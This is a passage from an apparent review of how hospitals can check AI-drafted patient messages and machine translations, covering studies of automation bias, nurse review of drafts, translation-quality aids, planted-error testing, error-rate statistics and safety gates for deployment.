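The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.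 The review suggests that fluent text could make the bias stronger, though none of the studies it found tested this directly.

The translators may have done better than the doctors partly because their task was easier to check. A translator can compare each sentence with its source. A doctor reviewing a reply has to work out what it should have contained, and nothing on the screen shows that a warning about a blood clot is missing. The two studies also measured different things, so translators might look worse in a test with planted errors.

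Careful checking takes up time that the draft was supposed to save. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death, so skimming them would be dangerous. In another, doctors with access to drafts in their real inboxes spent more time reading and no less time replying. A third study also found no time savings, although staff reported a lighter workload.

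C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports on a July 2026 Dartmouth study, based on 146,000 real portal messages, which found that doctors can take longer to edit an AI draft than to write the reply themselves. The drafts often included errors and unnecessary details and left out relevant follow-up questions. If a hospital cuts staff hours because it expects faster replies, its reviewers could have too little time to find these problems.

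### Nurses with specialist backup

*A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support* (Diao, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports a test of a stricter review process at a hospital in Huaian, China. Qwen2-7B, a small language model running on the hospital's own computers, drafted 188 messages in Mandarin for patients receiving immunotherapy for bladder cancer. The drafts responded to test questions and scenarios rather than live messages. Two specialist nurses reviewed each draft independently. A doctor or pathologist then ruled on 78 drafts because the nurses disagreed or the content was high-risk or complex.

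Only 7 of the 188 drafts needed no change, while 122 needed minor edits and 52 needed major ones. The remaining 7 were so unsafe or misleading that staff had to withhold or rewrite them.

| Problem the reviewers found | Drafts (of 188) |
|---|---|
| Language too difficult for patients | 63 |
| Insufficient advice on when to seek more urgent help | 39 |
| No mention of uncertainty or of the need to consider the patient's wider condition | 34 |
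| Missing warning about a dangerous symptom | 26 |
| Too reassuring | 15 |
| Error in explaining a pathology result | 11 |
| Treatment recommendation that the model was not supposed to make | 7 |
| Too much read into a biomarker, such as a genetic test result | 5 |

A draft could have several of these problems. Apart from difficult language, the three most common problems were omissions, which nurses corrected by adding text, such as advice to go to hospital if a symptom got worse.

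The study shows what the reviewers changed, but it doesn't show whether they missed any errors. It reports that after review every message gave appropriate escalation advice and none was falsely reassuring. The researchers assigned those results rather than measuring them, because they assumed reviewers would correct or withhold any unsafe draft before its release. The doctors in Biro's study show why a hospital can't take that for granted.

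Having two nurses made a difference. They disagreed about how much revision a draft needed in 48 of the 188 cases, and in 7 of the 16 scenarios that involved serious side effects of immunotherapy.

The model also performed worst on those 16 scenarios. It under-triaged seven of them and gave unsafe reassurance in five. Diao and colleagues consider the model suited to drafting routine education and explaining standard pathology terms if nurses review the drafts. They found it unsuitable without closer supervision for explaining warning signs or biomarkers, interpreting what pathology findings mean for a patient's risk, or triaging side effects.

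Newer and larger models needed much less correction on the study's 54 triage cases.

| Model | Cases under-triaged | Drafts that needed major edits or rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 11 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 2 |

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it may make its reviewers less watchful. A nurse who finds major problems in 2 of 54 drafts has less reason to read the next one closely than a nurse who finds them in 17. The hospital therefore has to measure reviewers' performance again when it changes models.

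### What a reviewer needs

These studies suggest that a reviewer needs at least five things to catch an error:

- The source text. If a nurse sees only a summary that leaves out the black stool, she can't know that the woman on a blood thinner mentioned it.
- Knowledge of both languages. The nurses in Huaian needed only Mandarin, but a nurse who reads no Vietnamese gains nothing from seeing the woman's original message.
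- Clinical knowledge. A translator could confirm that a reply about a stomach bug says the same thing in both languages without suspecting ketoacidosis.
- Time. Editing took more than 11 minutes per passage in Armenian, so a schedule based on the Arabic figure of 3.5 minutes would force the Armenian editor to skip things.
- Authority to refuse. The nurses in Huaian could withhold a draft and bring in a doctor. If the screen offers only "edit" and "send", a reviewer who distrusts the whole draft has no good option.

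Few people meet both the second and third conditions, so a hospital often needs two reviewers, even where the law only requires a translator to review machine translation.

Meeting all five is still not enough if the reviewer's attention drifts. It might help to have the nurse read the message and record its urgency before she sees the agent's rating, so that she can compare the rating with her own judgement. This would take longer, and a hospital would need to test whether it reduces automation bias.

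### Helping readers who know only one language

When no bilingual reviewer is available, software can give the reader clues about a translation's quality. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of clue with 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 30 saw a quality estimation system's label, which described in words how much of the meaning the translation had kept. The other 35 saw a back-translation into English.

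The labels led to better decisions overall, on a measure that also takes the doctors' confidence into account. But the back-translations were better at exposing the most dangerous errors. Bilingual doctors had rated nine of the translations as carrying a moderate to life-threatening risk. The quality estimation system gave only two of those nine its worst label. It labelled five as retaining most of the meaning and two as fully consistent with the English.

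Ki, Duh and Carpuat, who developed the question-based checking method AskQE, ran a similar experiment in *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) with 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. Each participant judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance, once without help and once with one of four aids. Half of the translations were safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, and half needed a bilingual person to check them first.

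| Aid | What the reader sees | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | Suspect Spanish words in colours that show how serious the error is | No significant improvement |
| Explanation | A short assessment of the translation by Llama 3 70B | Better |
| Back-translation | The Spanish text translated back into English | Better |
| Question table | Answers drawn from the English original beside answers drawn from the back-translation | Better, and significantly more so than with highlights or explanations |

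Highlights probably failed because they marked words the readers couldn't understand. The labels in the earlier experiment may have helped because they were in plain English. When the software found nothing, the screen said the AI had not detected any errors, which may have reassured people about a bad translation. Highlights and explanations changed more decisions than the other two aids did, but more often changed them from right to wrong. Participants found the question table most helpful and least tiring.

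The task remained hard, and only 25 of the 73 participants got more than 70% of their decisions right overall, when guessing would get about half right. They were better at recognising good translations than bad ones, although recognising bad ones is more useful for preventing harm. Ki and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which back-translation made people more confident in translations without making their decisions more accurate. A nurse should therefore treat a mismatch as a reason to call an interpreter, but not take a match as proof that she doesn't need one.

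Both experiments tested translations out of English, so the readers understood the original. A nurse who can't read Vietnamese can't check the translation of a Vietnamese message by translating the English back, because the result is also in Vietnamese. A second English translation from an unrelated system would be more useful. If one translation has "stool" and the other has "fertiliser", she knows what to ask the interpreter about.

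### When patients run the tool themselves

Often nobody is available to check a model's output. Miftaroski and colleagues tested whether language models could make German health texts easier to read, using simple prompts of the kind a layperson might write, and concluded that experts should check the results. Dave (2026), in *Who Reviews the Rewrite?*, objected that this advice works for a hospital, which can have an expert check a leaflet before publishing it, but not for patients who paste a confusing text into a chatbot. These patients want an immediate explanation and have nobody to check it.

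Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues (2026), in *Authors’ Reply*, agreed that future studies should state in advance which of the two situations they are testing, but said their paper had already distinguished them. The exchange also covered how hard the expert's job is. Three reviewers with a background in medical informatics had checked the rewritten texts for false or out-of-context statements. They agreed 54.6% of the time, only modestly better than chance (0.264 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

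Dave argued that this score could reflect ambiguous texts, differences between the reviewers or both, because the study had not published its rating rules. Miftaroski and colleagues accepted the point about the rules but replied that they had never intended to test accuracy systematically. The errors they found, such as a statement about myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) that a model had taken out of context, were real regardless of the score. They agreed with Dave that nobody had yet shown whether a model's draft plus expert review is better than a text that a person writes in the usual way.

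A hospital can't review what its patients' own apps produce, but it can put the most important instruction first and write it in short sentences that leave little to simplify. Tests of a tool that patients run themselves have to include patients. Dave recommends measuring whether they understand the text, recognise errors in it and know what they would do next, and whether they trust it too much or too little.

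### Following a fact through the whole chain

A service can fail even when its components and reviewers are good, so the hospital has to run complete cases and track what happens to the critical facts. Briva-Iglesias criticises existing evaluations for judging the quality of texts while neglecting whether patients understand them and act correctly. For each test case, clinicians should write down the critical facts and the right outcome before the agent receives the message.

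| Critical fact | Where it enters the chain | What has to happen at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two tablets a day instead of one | The woman's message | A prescriber sees both numbers and decides what she should take. |
| Black stool | The woman's message | A nurse receives the case as urgent and reaches her that night. |
| "Do not wait until Thursday" | The nurse's reply | The woman understands that she has to go to hospital now. |

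Testers then record the first step at which each fact changed and whether a later step or a person corrected it. If the Vietnamese reply omits the "not", the woman reads "Wait until Thursday". Testers would mark the whole case as a failure because she would stay at home, whereas an average quality score would not.

Testing the whole chain also shows how much a step depends on the information it receives. In the bladder cancer study, Qwen2-7B under-triaged 17 of 40 scenarios when it was given only the symptoms, and 10 when it was also given the patient's pathology findings. A router could therefore do well when tested with full records but badly in a chain that passes it only a summary.

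Early tests should not involve real patients. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal* (2026) recommends a secure, isolated copy of the messaging system, because connecting an unfinished tool to live records can damage data and endanger patients. Such a copy can't show whether a nurse will open an urgent message at 21:40 on a busy night. The hospital can test this with drills in which staff handle a test case during a normal shift and call the real interpreter line.

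### Planting known errors

A hospital doesn't know how many real errors its reviewers miss, because it never learns about most of them. If it plants errors, it can calculate the share that staff catch, as Biro and colleagues did. It can test the software by replacing a correct translation with a faulty one and checking whether the later steps or a hard trigger respond. It can test reviewers by adding faulty drafts to their normal queue, with a block that stops the system from sending those drafts to anyone.

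Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because errors that are too obvious would make reviewers look better than they are. The experiment with 73 English speakers drew on a collection of translations that researchers had altered in eight ways, some minor and some critical. A hospital should plant omissions, changed doses, lost negations and false reassurance, and copy some of them from its own past incidents.

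Small tests give only rough estimates. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the observed catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Planted drafts also take up reviewers' time, and staff may resent what looks like a trap. The hospital should tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, and use the results to change the workload or the screen before it blames anyone.

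### What zero errors in 300 cases means

Suppose a hospital runs 300 complete cases and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of cases. At 1,000 messages a day, a 1% rate of serious errors would mean ten every day.

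| Cases tested with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 54 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second row applies to the newer models in the bladder cancer study. GPT-5.5 had no severe under-triage in 54 scenarios, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of what the agent will see in use. Three hundred cases written by clinicians are not, and models have done much worse on real messages than on scripted ones. The calculation also assumes that the people who mark the results notice every error. If they notice 80% of errors, finding none in 300 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.2%, or up to 2.8% if they notice only 35%.

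A single total can also hide how little evidence there is for some languages. If 270 of the 300 cases are in Spanish, 15 in Vietnamese and 15 in Somali, the result is fairly strong for Spanish, but it can't rule out serious errors in almost one in five Somali cases. Hospitals should therefore publish the number of cases and errors for each language. Briva-Iglesias warns that AI translation could make healthcare both more efficient and more unequal if it works well in the dominant languages but remains unreliable in the others.

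### Checking the cases that nobody escalated

Staff naturally look at the cases the agent escalates. From those they can tell how many escalations were justified, but not how many emergencies the agent missed. To find missed emergencies, a clinician who reads the patient's language or works with a translator has to read a random sample of the original messages the agent did not escalate.

At a hospital where the agent escalates 60 of 1,000 messages a day, checking ten of the other 940 each day would give a sample of 300 in a month. If none were emergencies, the agent could still be missing as many as nine a day. The sample has to be random within each language. The hospital can check a larger share of messages in rare languages, or even all of them, and adjust the overall rate to account for this. It can also look up patients who came to the emergency department within a few days of writing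 and see how the agent handled their messages.

Many services skip this kind of monitoring. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (2026) reports that systematic reviews of health chatbots consistently identify the lack of assessment after deployment as a critical gap.

### Testing again after every change

Test results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that give advice after childbirth, recommends continuous validation because a model's behaviour can change when its supplier updates it. It also recommends recording the model version and keeping an audit trail. Without those records, staff can't tell whether an error came from the old model or the new one.

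The hospital should rerun the same set of cases after each update and compare the results case by case. If an update corrects ten cases and breaks ten others, the average stays the same, even though one of the new failures may be a missed emergency. The hospital should also add some new cases each time, because developers may have adjusted the system to suit the old ones. It should also retest after a change to the prompt, glossary, queue or night rota, because any of these can change the results as much as a new model can.

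### Safety gates that a good average can't offset

A system can pass on its average score and still fail at the task that matters most. In October 2026, Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposed a way to prevent this for AI systems that patients talk to. The proposal covers five areas of performance, along with governance:

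- recognising speech that has clinical consequences
- preserving the intended meaning
- fitting the advice to local clinical practice
- recognising danger and escalating to a person who can actually respond
- making sure patients understand what they hear and can act on it

Before testing, the hospital states what the system is for, and clinicians define which failures are critical. Each area then needs its own evidence, and if the system fails certain requirements, good results elsewhere can't make up for it.

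For example, a system might score 98%, 97%, 96% and 95% in four of the areas but only 74% in recognising danger. Its average of 92% would pass if the hospital required an average of 90%, but the system would fail a separate gate for recognising danger. Hussein describes a hypothetical service that follows up Somali-speaking patients after surgery, where one missed warning sign could block deployment despite a good average.

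Hussein describes the framework as an untested concept. It sets no universal numerical thresholds, and nobody has shown that it would improve patients' outcomes or that hospitals could carry it out.

If a single missed warning sign blocks a system, a supplier can improve its chance of passing by testing fewer cases. A system that misses 0.5% of warning signs has a 78% chance of passing a test of 50 cases, but only an 8% chance of passing one of 500. A gate should therefore set either a minimum number of cases or a limit on the highest plausible error rate. A limit of 1% would require about 300 cases with a warning sign in each language, with no misses.

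Collecting 300 such cases in Somali would be slow and expensive, and a strict requirement could keep Somali speakers waiting for a tool that Spanish speakers already have. Hussein wants the evaluation to depend on the task and its risk, which would let the hospital open the tool to Somali speakers in stages. It could start with messages about parking and opening hours while a human interpreter still makes the calls after surgery.
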